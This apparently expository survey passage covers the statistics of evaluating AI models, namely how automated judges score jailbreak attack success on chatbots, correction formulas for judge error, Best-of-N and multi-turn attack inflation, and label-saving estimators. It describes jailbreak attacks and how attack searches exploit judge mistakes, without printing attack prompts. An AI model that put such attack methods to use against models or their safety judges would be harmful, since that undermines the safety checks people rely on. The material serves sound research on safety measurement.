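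An attacker could probably reverse many of the program's choices by changing only the query image, in a way that hardly anyone could see. In the worked example of the score, the program's choice depended on a similarity gap of 0.28. When Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked DreamSim with changes of L2 size 1.0, the average distance between a photograph and its own altered copy rose from 0 to 0.6. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second is a distance from a copy and the score uses distances from a set of references.

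The score agrees closely with people on unaltered photographs, which are what it is given in ordinary use. The risk would come from people trying to raise the score, and Zimmermann and colleagues begin their paper by remarking that "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize". A developer who trained a network to score well would change which photographs activate each unit, not the photographs' pixels. The training could exploit DreamSim only by making units respond to ordinary photographs that DreamSim wrongly treats as alike, which is harder than adding a speckle.

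DreamSim weights appearance more heavily than category, which could distort the score even without an attacker. This adds to the suspicion that the score underrates units that respond to abstract concepts, such as celebration, because their top images may look quite different from one another.

Both possibilities would be easy to check. Someone could recalculate the scores with robust CLIP in place of DreamSim to see whether the units keep their ranks, then attack the query images under each metric. The much weaker results with LPIPS had already shown that the choice of metric matters.

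## How well do automated judges measure a language model's resistance to attack?

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label, which a program can check by comparing two words. There is no such test for attacks on a chatbot, in which the attacker words a harmful request to try to get the model to answer instead of refusing. Someone has to read the reply and decide whether it is harmful. It may be a refusal, a warning that includes some useful details, an obvious joke, or confident instructions that would never work.

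Researchers send models thousands of requests meant to draw out harmful output, so they usually leave it to an automated judge to decide whether each attempt succeeded. Some judges are classifiers trained to recognise harmful text, and others are general language models given written instructions. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that the judge counts as having produced harmful output. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on this kind of testing and found that 66 reported an attack success rate.

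Only 5 of the 76 papers wrote their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or counted whatever their judge flagged. To see how much this matters, Wan and colleagues ran eight common judges on the same 1,040 answers from two models, after one member of the team had labelled the answers and found 48 (4.6%) harmful. The measured attack success rate for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge. The judges' agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.21 to 0.81.

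The choice of judge could change which model looked safer. Human labellers judged attacks successful in 4.2% of Llama-2's answers and 5.0% of Llama-3's, which is practically no difference. The figures were 3.5% and 7.7% with OpenAI's moderation tool. With a classifier from the HarmBench project, they were 4.4% and 1.9%, although that gap may be due to chance.

Some of these disagreements are about what counts as harm. When Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two judges flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody. People also find such cases hard. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 answers and settled their disagreements, but they could call only 132 clearly safe or clearly harmful. The set was chosen to include many answers on which judges had disagreed, so a typical set would be less ambiguous.

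Some of the requests used to test a model may be ones it is allowed to answer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten requests about politics that an earlier study had used as examples of violations of OpenAI's rules. They found that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high attack success rate on such requests doesn't show that a model is unsafe.

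### Judges compared with people

Developers usually check a judge against human labels before releasing it, and they tend to find high agreement. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, suspected that this agreement would not hold in attack tests, where the attack, the model and the topic can all differ from those in the original check. They tested four open-weight models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. They used five attack methods, the simplest of which was to make the request directly.

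People then rated 6,642 of the answers on a five-point scale, from explicit refusal (1) to full compliance (5). Answers rated 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful. An attempt to comply counted even if the instructions in the answer would not work. The raters classed 1,437 answers (22%) as harmful and 5,205 (78%) as harmless. The paper swaps these two percentages, but it also reports that higher ratings were less common, which matches the counts.

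Schwinn and colleagues compared four judges with the human labels on 2,746 of these answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pairing of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. The paper gives two figures for the judges' average accuracy, 53% and 57%. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and as high as 58% on those from a larger model, Gemma-27B. A different threshold for flagging answers would not have helped much. For example, JailJudge's AUC (0.5 is chance) on Llama-3.1-8B's answers was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

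These results partly reflect how the researchers chose the answers. Most attempts end in an obvious refusal, so to save labelling effort they kept only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. Because StrongREJECT flagged every answer in the balanced set, it would score 50% there, as would any judge that always agreed with it. A judge that does no better than chance on this set can therefore still be very good at telling plain refusals from harmful instructions.

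People judged 78% of the StrongREJECT-flagged answers they read to be harmless, so the study is strong evidence about false alarms. It is much weaker evidence about how often StrongREJECT misses harmful answers, because nobody read the ones it passed.

Errors in the human labels can't explain the result either. Members of the team reviewed 90 of the hired raters' assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels. If 5% of all labels were wrong in each direction, about 19% of the answers labelled harmful would be harmless, because harmless answers were much more common. Even then, a perfect judge would score about 90% on the balanced set.

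Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used 596 answers that no judge had filtered in this way. HarmBench's developers had collected them to check their classifier, and three people had labelled each one. The last column of the table shows the attack success rate that each judge would report, calculated from its precision and recall.

| Who decides | Precision | Recall | Answers counted as harmful |
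|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | | | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The classifier found nearly all the harmful answers but also flagged a fair number of harmless ones. The three general models were usually right when they flagged an answer, but they missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful ones. The same answers could therefore give an attack success rate of 3% or 53%, depending on the judge.

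These are small models by current standards, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so the low recall may not apply to stronger models. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o, a general model given written criteria for harm, agreed best with the human labels. The classifier's recall on the 596 answers may be inflated, since those answers came from its own developers. It found only 27 of the 48 harmful answers in Wan and colleagues' comparison, a recall of 0.56.

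Raw agreement can hide such problems. For *MultiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a large collection of attacks that span several turns of conversation, and had people check a sample of the judges' verdicts. On answers from DeepSeek-7B, the judge Llama Guard agreed with people 77% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.145, and it flagged 60% of the harmless answers.

The published figures fit a sample of 149 answers, of which people considered 134 harmful. A judge that always answered "harmful" would then have agreed with people 90% of the time, which is more often than Llama Guard did. The kappa is low partly because harmless answers were rare, as in the prevalence paradox. The sample would have included only 15 harmless answers, so the 60% figure is also very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 80%.

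### Correcting a success rate

If we know a judge's precision and recall, we can estimate how many answers are really harmful. Multiplying the share of flagged answers by the precision gives the share that are both flagged and harmful. These are only a part of all the harmful answers, and the recall is the size of that part, so we divide by it:

$$\text{true rate} = \text{flagged rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

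If the HarmBench classifier flags 40% of a model's answers, the precision and recall in the table imply a true rate of $0.40 \times 0.835/0.974$, or about 34%. A judge with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.3 would flag only about 11% of the same answers, since $0.34 \times 0.3/0.9 \approx 0.11$. A paper that used this judge would report a rate less than a third of the HarmBench classifier's, which would make the same model look much safer.

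Both Gao and Schwinn and colleagues suggest a simpler correction, multiplying the success rate by precision alone. This works well enough for the classifier, giving 33%, because the classifier misses almost nothing. For the other judge, it lowers the rate from 11% to 10%, when the true rate is 34%. Gao acknowledges that the simple correction can't fix low recall. Schwinn and colleagues had no labels for unflagged answers, so they could not have used their own labels to estimate recall, which the full correction requires.

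Precision falls when harmful answers become rarer, as in the earlier example of the working judge, so it is risky to apply the precision measured in one test to another. Gao's figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged 52 of 326 harmless answers, a false-alarm rate of 16%. The next table shows how its precision changes with the true success rate if the recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

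| True success rate | Answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 53% | 0.83 |
| 30% | 40% | 0.72 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.24 |
| 1% | 17% | 0.06 |

The drop in precision may partly explain why people found only 22% of the answers flagged by StrongREJECT harmful. It also makes the first formula give a wrong estimate if the precision comes from a set with a different share of harmful answers. For a model with a true success rate of 5%, the classifier would flag 20% of answers, and the formula would estimate a success rate of 17% from the old precision and recall.

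A safer formula uses the false-alarm rate in place of precision. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported rate is

$$\text{flagged rate} = r\alpha + f(1-\alpha)$$

which we can rearrange to get

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - f}{r - f}$$

Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since the 1970s, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges, along with a confidence interval. For the example with 40% flagged, it gives $(0.40 - 0.16)/(0.974 - 0.16)$, or about 30% instead of 34%. The estimates differ because the 34% figure depends on precision staying the same from one test to the next, while the 30% figure depends on the false-alarm rate staying the same.

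But the false-alarm rate may change too. The HarmBench classifier flagged 33 of the 1,040 answers in Wan and colleagues' study, or 3.2%. With the error rates from Gao's study, the formula would give a true success rate of −16%, which is impossible. The classifier's false-alarm rate on these answers was only 0.6%, probably because most of them were plain refusals that are hard to mistake for anything else. So researchers need to measure a judge's error rates on answers from the test whose result they want to correct.

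Comparisons between models are even less reliable. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on two models and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. For model A, it catches 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so it reports a success rate of 46%. For model B, the figures are 90% and 30%, so it reports 60%. The judge's errors alone make model B look much less safe.

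Using one correction for both models can make this worse. The formula divides by $r - f$, so when a weak judge has an $r - f$ of 0.2, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes five points in the result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the problem with judges that marked exam answers right or wrong. In biology, one judge's $r - f$ was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. A shared correction in this subject could make the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true result. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model first, and finds that some other ways of combining human and machine labels work better with weak judges.

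### When a judge helps to choose the attack

Attackers often try many times, and a paper may count a request as a success if any one of the answers is harmful. More tries then raise the success rate, even if the judge is perfect. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The new method had 392 answers per request, while the rival had one. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. The two success rates don't show which method is better because the methods had such different numbers of tries.

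Researchers sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each to test the effect of repetition alone. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge.

An imperfect judge adds false alarms to this. If it wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $K$ tries is

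$$1 - (1-f)^K$$

If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers as harmful, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63% after 1,000 tries and almost 100% after 10,000. These figures assume that mistakes are independent, but a judge is likely to repeat the same mistake, so the true chance is lower. Ten thousand tries is realistic, since Best-of-N, one of the methods that Schwinn and colleagues tested, makes up to that many per request and keeps the answer that a judge scores as most harmful.

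The highest of many noisy judge scores is usually too high, because an answer can score highest either by being harmful or by triggering a mistake in the judge. The same applies to methods that use a judge's score to improve an attack step by step. In an example from Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the methods compared, but the lowest after they multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

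They also found that people did not rate answers from later stages of an attack's search as more harmful than those from earlier stages. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because StrongREJECT had flagged every labelled answer, including the early ones, so the comparison left out the early attempts that had failed.

One remedy is to choose the attack with one judge and count successes with another. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this lowered the success rate only modestly in the study with 392 answers. However, the study's two judges had the same kind of training on similar data and probably shared many mistakes, so an unrelated judge or a person would be a better check.

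*MultiBreak* shows how much a measured success rate can depend on the judge. Song and colleagues used Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini both to decide which attacks to keep and to measure how often those attacks succeeded. The success rate against DeepSeek-7B was 83% according to Llama Guard and 27% according to GPT-4o-mini. Two newer judges that had not been used to select the attacks gave rates of 74% and 44%. All four judges gave these attacks higher success rates than most older collections, so the attacks clearly have some effect, but these figures don't establish how often they work.

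### Easier requests, harder tests

Corrected success rates are the most useful of the proposed fixes if researchers measure both kinds of error. To do that, they need human labels for some of the answers the judge passed and some it flagged. Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack. Wan and colleagues suggest reporting results from more than one judge, which takes little extra work and would at least show whether a conclusion depends on the choice of judge.

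Schwinn and colleagues also advise against stopping at the first flagged answer. If 22% of flagged answers are harmful, one flagged answer is weak evidence that the attack worked. With ten flagged answers to the same request, the chance that at least one is harmful would be $1 - 0.78^{10}$, or 92%, if the judge's mistakes were independent. They probably aren't, because all ten answers are about the same topic and the judge may misjudge them for the same reason.

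Adding more judges may not help much, because for several of the 100 requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

Schwinn and colleagues built ReliableBench from their data by keeping only the requests whose answers are easy to judge. They ranked the 100 requests by the judges' average accuracy and kept the top 41, which raised average accuracy to 70%. Some of that gain is probably luck, because each request had about 66 labelled answers on average, which gives a judge's accuracy on one request a standard error of about 6 points. Even if all the requests were equally hard, picking the 41 with the highest measured accuracy could raise the average by up to 6 points. A fair test would need new labels for the same 41 requests.

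More seriously, a benchmark of easy cases would tend to measure resistance to obvious harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* found that judges do better on explicit harm such as violence than on bad advice in regulated fields such as finance, so a model could do well on the benchmark while giving dangerous financial advice. And 70% is still low for a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers.

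Dropping the answers that judges disagree on can make the judges look far more consistent than they are. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) ran seven judges on about 563,000 answers and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Kappa was only 0.23, but it rose to about 0.81 after they dropped the 45% of answers on which the judges were most divided.

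JudgeStressTest, also from Schwinn and colleagues, does the opposite of ReliableBench by collecting 971 answers on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label. Judges that were right just over half the time overall were right on only 17% to 30% of the answers that the other three got wrong, so these answers seem to be hard for judges in general. The set could help developers find faults that many judges share.

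A score on this set does not estimate a judge's ordinary accuracy, and comparing a new judge with the original four would be unfair to the four, because the set was built from their mistakes. Wrong human labels will also tend to collect in the set. When a rater mislabels an easy answer, all four judges may be right and still count as wrong, which puts the answer in the set. Someone should therefore check the labels again before using the set to rank judges.

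Stress tests can avoid this problem by starting from answers with clear labels and changing them. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that rewrites an answer in two ways. Some rewrites keep the meaning, so the judge's verdict should stay the same, and others reverse the correct label, so the verdict should change. Together they test for the two failures Tramèr and colleagues described in image classifiers, which are reacting to changes that don't affect the correct label and ignoring changes that do.

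Four judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were fairly robust when they only had to classify a short answer as harmful or harmless, but none was reliable on every benchmark. When judging records of AI agents at work, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly identified 15 of the 16 records edited to follow the rules but only 11 of the 16 edited to break them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on the rule-following records, correctly identifying 12 of them and 14 of the rule-breaking ones. The samples are too small to rank the judges, since most of the benchmarks contributed only ten original items.

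## How much human labelling can automated proxies save?

Researchers need human labels to measure an automated judge's error rates, but they could use the same labels to estimate the attack success rate without the judge. Adding the judge is worthwhile only if it gives the same precision with fewer labels. The same statistics apply whether the proxy scores chatbot replies, summaries or explanations of units.

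### Adding a proxy to a small set of labels

Suppose that people's labels are expensive but right on average, and that a proxy is cheap but wrong on average by an unknown amount. People label $n$ items chosen at random. The proxy scores those items and $N$ others. If $h_i$ is the human label for item $i$ and $f_i$ is the proxy's score, the combined estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - f_i)$$

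The first term is the proxy's average over the large set. The second is the average human label minus the average proxy label on the labelled items, and adding it cancels the proxy's bias. For example, an automated judge flags 53% of 20,000 unlabelled answers as harmful. In a labelled sample of 400, people call 50% harmful and the judge flags 51%. The estimate is $0.53 + (0.50 - 0.51) = 0.52$.

A bad proxy can add more noise than information, so it helps to give the proxy a weight $\lambda$:

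$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar h_n + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

Here $\bar h_n$ and $\bar f_n$ are averages over the labelled items, and $\bar f_N$ is the proxy's average over the rest. A weight of 1 gives the first formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the proxy. The two proxy averages have the same expected value, so any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased. If $N$ is very large, $\bar f_N$ hardly varies, and the variance of the estimate is

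$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_h^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_h\sigma_f + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2\right)$$

where $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the labels and the proxy scores, and $\rho$ is their correlation. This is smallest when $\lambda = \rho\,\sigma_h/\sigma_f$, which gives

$$\frac{\sigma_h^2}{n}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

The proxy therefore multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, which has the same effect as having $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many labels. With 400 labels and a true rate of 50%, the standard error from labels alone is $0.5/\sqrt{400} = 0.025$. A proxy with a correlation of 0.8 multiplies this error by $\sqrt{1-0.64} = 0.6$.

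| What goes into the estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 400 labels | 0.025 | 400 |
| and 400 further proxy scores | 0.021 | about 590 |
| and 20,000 further proxy scores | 0.0153 | about 1,070 |
| and unlimited proxy scores | 0.015 | about 1,100 |

Adding more proxy scores soon stops helping, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the labelled sample. A good judge can realistically reach a correlation of 0.8 with human labels on a balanced set. On the 596 answers that Gao used, the HarmBench classifier's verdicts correlated with the human labels at 0.81.

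Survey statisticians have long used estimates of this kind. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended them to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients, and proved that its confidence intervals are valid for any machine-learning model. In the basic version, the labelled and unlabelled items must come from the same population, and the model must not have learned from either set. A researcher who adjusts a judge's instructions until it agrees with the 400 labels, and then uses those labels to measure the gap, will underestimate the gap. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also stresses this condition.

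The original method gave the proxy full weight, which can make the estimate less precise. In the example above, a proxy with a correlation of 0.3 and the same spread as the labels would raise the standard error from 0.025 to about 0.030. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) estimates the best weight from the data, which would instead lower the standard error to about 0.024. A useless proxy then does essentially no harm, unlike a weak judge in the correction based on recall and false alarms.

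### Why early savings were small

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) had already tried a version of the weighted estimate on machine-written text in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. They collected 10,000 human judgements of news summaries and answers to questions, and combined them with standard metrics such as ROUGE, which counts the words a text shares with a reference text. Using the metrics reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13%.

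ROUGE seemed to track human judgement well when Chaganty and colleagues compared whole systems, but its correlation with human judgements of one system's individual answers was only 0.31. The saving depends on this second correlation, so by the formula above, 100 human labels combined with ROUGE are about as informative as 111 labels alone.

Human noise limits the saving too. Let $\rho$ now be the metric's correlation with the average rating that an unlimited number of people would give. Let $\gamma$ be the variance between people who rate the same text, divided by the variance of those average ratings from text to text. Each label is then worth

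$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho^2+\gamma}$$

labels without the metric. For ratings of a summary's overall quality, $\gamma$ was 1.00, so even a perfect metric would only have halved the number of ratings needed. Chaganty and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimate based on the same metric can do better in the worst case.

They reduced the noise by asking people to correct each summary instead of rating it from 1 to 3, and measuring how much of the text people changed. This lowered $\gamma$ to 0.36. But a correction cost about $0.40 and a rating about $0.15. At those prices, ratings still give more precision per dollar, relative to the spread between summaries, unless the metric is almost perfect.

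### The limit for the newest models

Modern judges agree with people far more often than ROUGE did, but the savings they offer are still limited where evaluators need them most. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge agrees with the true verdicts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its own task, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5. The judge can then at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts it supplies. The proof covers yes-or-no scores, labels drawn at random, and any unbiased estimate that uses only the scores and not the content of the items.

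Take a model that fails on a share $x$ of the items and a judge that is wrong equally often. The judge's mistakes do the least damage if they are all false alarms. It then flags $2x$ of the items, half of them correctly, and

$$\rho^2 = \frac{1-2x}{2(1-x)}$$

which is always below one half. For a model that fails 5% of the time, this is 0.47, so each label is worth 1.9. If half of the judge's mistakes are misses instead, $\rho^2$ falls to 0.22 and each label is worth only 1.3, although the judge still agrees with people on 95% of the items. In the worked example the judge did much better because the model failed half the time, so the judge's mistakes were few compared with the failures it had to find.

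This is a serious problem for evaluating the newest models, because they often do better than any available judge. In safety tests, the limit can apply even to a judge that recognises harm well. If a chatbot answers 99% of attacks safely, the limit applies unless the judge agrees with people more than 99% of the time. Rare failures also reduce the savings from judges accurate enough to avoid the limit. Wan and colleagues' study had 1,040 answers, of which 4.6% were harmful. The HarmBench classifier agreed with the human labels 97% of the time, but its correlation with them was 0.67. That makes each human label worth 1.8 labels, compared with 2.9 on Gao's more balanced set.

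Dorner and colleagues found similar results in experiments with several judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and with GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, a judge made each label worth more than two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's stated probabilities helped somewhat, but still did not make a label worth more than two for the best models. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof does not depend on which models are involved.

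Relying on the judge alone would be worse. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and each model under test correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. If the judge's answers are used as the answer key, every extra correct answer counts as a mistake, and the best model comes last. Even a judge with 85% agreement can misstate a model's score by 15 points in either direction, so without further assumptions it can reliably rank only models more than 30 points apart.

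Dorner and colleagues point out some exceptions to this limit. It rises from two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, which can happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when developers have enough data to train a specialised judge. Researchers can also choose which items people label instead of drawing them at random, but grouping the items first and applying the estimate within each group rarely saved much more labelling for the best models.

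### When can a model replace an annotator?

Many researchers want to know whether a judge is good enough to replace an annotator without any correction. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares that person with the model. On each item, it checks which of the two agrees better with the remaining annotators, and a tie counts for both. Let $p_{\text{model}}$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and $p_{\text{person}}$ the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The model beats this annotator if the data show with statistical significance that

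$$p_{\text{model}} > p_{\text{person}} - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators after a correction for running several related tests.

Suppose that on 100 items the model is strictly better than an annotator on 10, strictly worse on 15, and tied on 75. Then $p_{\text{model}}$ is 0.85 and $p_{\text{person}}$ is 0.90. Before the correction, the model clearly beats the annotator with an allowance of 0.2 ($p \approx 0.002$) but not with 0.1 ($p \approx 0.16$). A model that is somewhat worse than every annotator can therefore pass. The allowance is also largest for experts, and mistakes may matter most in their work, so a medical or safety evaluation should probably use a smaller one.

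Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. None passed on MT-Bench or SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, when given only instructions, though two passed on SummEval after seeing four examples. All the models tested on photographs of skin lesions passed on questions about colour but struggled with those about shape. A model that passes on one task, or one part of a task, may therefore not pass on another.

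The test requires the same annotators to label the whole set, which is rare in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement within the group falls too far. By default, disagreement may rise by a tenth, so if people's chance-corrected agreement is 0.60, the mixed group must reach at least 0.56.

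Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). The pass rate was 47% when each model used the best of several prompts, but some of that increase is luck. They recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, since below that annotators share little judgement to preserve. They also warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators.

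The combined estimate is still needed when a judge passes either test, because a judge that is as good as a typical annotator overall may still favour one of the models being compared. A judge that fails can still reduce the number of human labels needed if researchers correct for its bias.

### Choosing what to show people

The cost of human tests also depends on which items people see. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether a description such as "lizard" fits a unit's activity on all 50,000 images in a test collection, not only on the few that activate it most. They score a description by how well the unit's activity correlates with whether people see the concept in each image. Having three people label every image would cost about $600 per description.

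Random sampling doesn't work well, because a sample of 90 images may not contain a single lizard. Oikarinen and colleagues instead use SigLIP, the image-text model, to guess where the concept appears. They then draw image $x$ with probability

$$q(x) \propto \left|\,a(x)\,c(x) + 0.001\,\right|$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activity and $c(x)$ is SigLIP's guess, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This favours images that affect the correlation most. To undo the favouritism, an image drawn 20 times as often as it would be under random sampling counts for a twentieth as much. In their tests, this gave the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the labels.

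Crowd workers were wrong about 13% of the time, so for a rare concept, as for rare harmful answers, most of the images they marked would be false alarms. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combine the answers with Bayes' rule. If $a$ of $m$ workers say that the concept is present, $\eta$ is the error rate and $\pi$ is the probability of the concept before anyone has looked, then

$$P(\text{present}) = \frac{\pi(1-\eta)^a\eta^{m-a}}{\pi(1-\eta)^a\eta^{m-a} + (1-\pi)\eta^a(1-\eta)^{m-a}}$$

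If the prior probability $\pi$ that a concept is present is 1% and two workers both say yes, the probability rises to only 31%. If $\pi$ is 50%, it rises to 98%. A majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present either way. Using SigLIP's guess for $\pi$ cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. The formula assumes that workers err independently, so it gives too much weight to their agreement if they all make the same mistake, such as confusing newts with lizards.

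Testing one description on 90 images, with two workers per image, cost $0.72. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations for $720, instead of an estimated $108,000. The forced-choice study of 767 units cost at least $12,000. Oikarinen and colleagues also scored the same five explanation methods with SigLIP in place of people. The average correlations for ResNet-50 were as follows.

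| Explanation method | SigLIP alone | People, same $\pi$ for every image | People, $\pi$ from SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.211 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.182 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.164 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.131 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. For ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect rose from fourth to second in the middle column, although its lead over CLIP-Dissect there is well within the margin of error. For the other network, a vision transformer, people and SigLIP ranked all five methods in the same order.

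Oikarinen and colleagues take the similar rankings as evidence that the automated score is reliable, but this evidence is weaker because SigLIP also helped to produce the winning explanations, choose the images and, in the last column, interpret people's answers. The middle column is the fairest check, and it still supports the winner. SigLIP's mistaken guesses also remain in the last column's results, whereas the combined estimate would measure the proxy's average error and remove it. The estimated savings come partly from a test with only five neurons, chosen for their clear concepts, so the savings may be smaller for vaguer descriptions.

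### Fitting a new metric to a few labels

A new product may have no suitable proxy. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds one from fewer than 100 pieces of human feedback, such as a thumbs up or down. A language model writes 17 candidate judges for the task, most of which check a single quality or follow a short scoring guide. A search step picks the most relevant metrics from these judges and 48 existing metrics. A regression then weights the selected metrics to predict the feedback, and a final report shows the weights.

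Ordinary regression would be unreliable with so few labels and so many overlapping metrics. Ryan and colleagues use partial least squares, which looks for one weighted sum of the metrics that varies together with the human scores as much as possible. If $X$ holds the standardised metric scores and $y$ the human ones, the weights are

$$w^* = \arg\max_{\|w\|_2=1} \operatorname{cov}(Xw, y)^2$$

They keep the metrics with the largest weights and fit the sum again.

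The measure of success was Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that the metric and people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With the language model Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics beat every alternative on all five tasks, but its tau was low, ranging from 0.15 for code suggestions to 0.38 for product descriptions. A tau of 0.38 means that, ignoring ties, the metric orders about 69% of pairs as people do.

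According to its abstract, AutoMetrics improves on an ordinary judge by up to 33.4%. For product descriptions, tau rose from 0.27 to 0.38, a larger gain of about 40%, but the margins of error overlap. On travel plans, with GPT-4o-mini instead of Qwen, AutoMetrics scored −0.03 and an ordinary judge scored 0.20. The method is promising when labels are scarce, but it doesn't reliably improve on a simpler judge.

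Metrics this weak would save few labels in the combined estimate. If both scores were normally distributed, a tau of 0.15 to 0.38 would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.23 to 0.56, and each label combined with the metric would be as informative as 1.05 to 1.5 labels alone. The labels used to fit the metric can't simply be reused to correct its bias, because the correction needs labels the metric hasn't learned from. A team with only 80 labels may do better to report their average.

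### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods treat the human labels as the target, so they reproduce any bias the labels have. A proxy can make the result more misleading. Suppose raters overstate the rate of harmful answers by five percentage points. With the 400 labels in the worked example, a 95% confidence interval would contain the true rate about 48% of the time. Adding the proxy would narrow the interval around the same wrong value, so it would contain the true rate only about 9% of the time.

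Statistics also can't show whether people are rewarding the right thing. In SummEval, longer summaries tend to get higher human scores, with a correlation of 0.79. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that removing an LLM judge's preference for length made the judge worse at finding the summaries that people rated best. The same correction helped on a test set whose human labels did not favour length. The longer summaries may really have been better, or their length may have impressed the raters, and the scores alone are consistent with both.

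Reference answers can be wrong as well. Crowd workers judged only 73.5% of the reference answers in Chaganty and colleagues' question set to be correct. The researchers checked 30 of the rejected answers and found that about 95% were wrong. One reference answer said that a pregnant woman can first feel the fetus move at 37 to 41 weeks, and two systems that gave the same answer received a perfect ROUGE score.

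When experts can label more reliably than crowd workers, researchers can use the same mathematics by treating the crowd workers' labels as the proxy and paying experts to label a small sample. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit then applies to the crowd workers' labels, which add little if the workers are less accurate than the model being evaluated.

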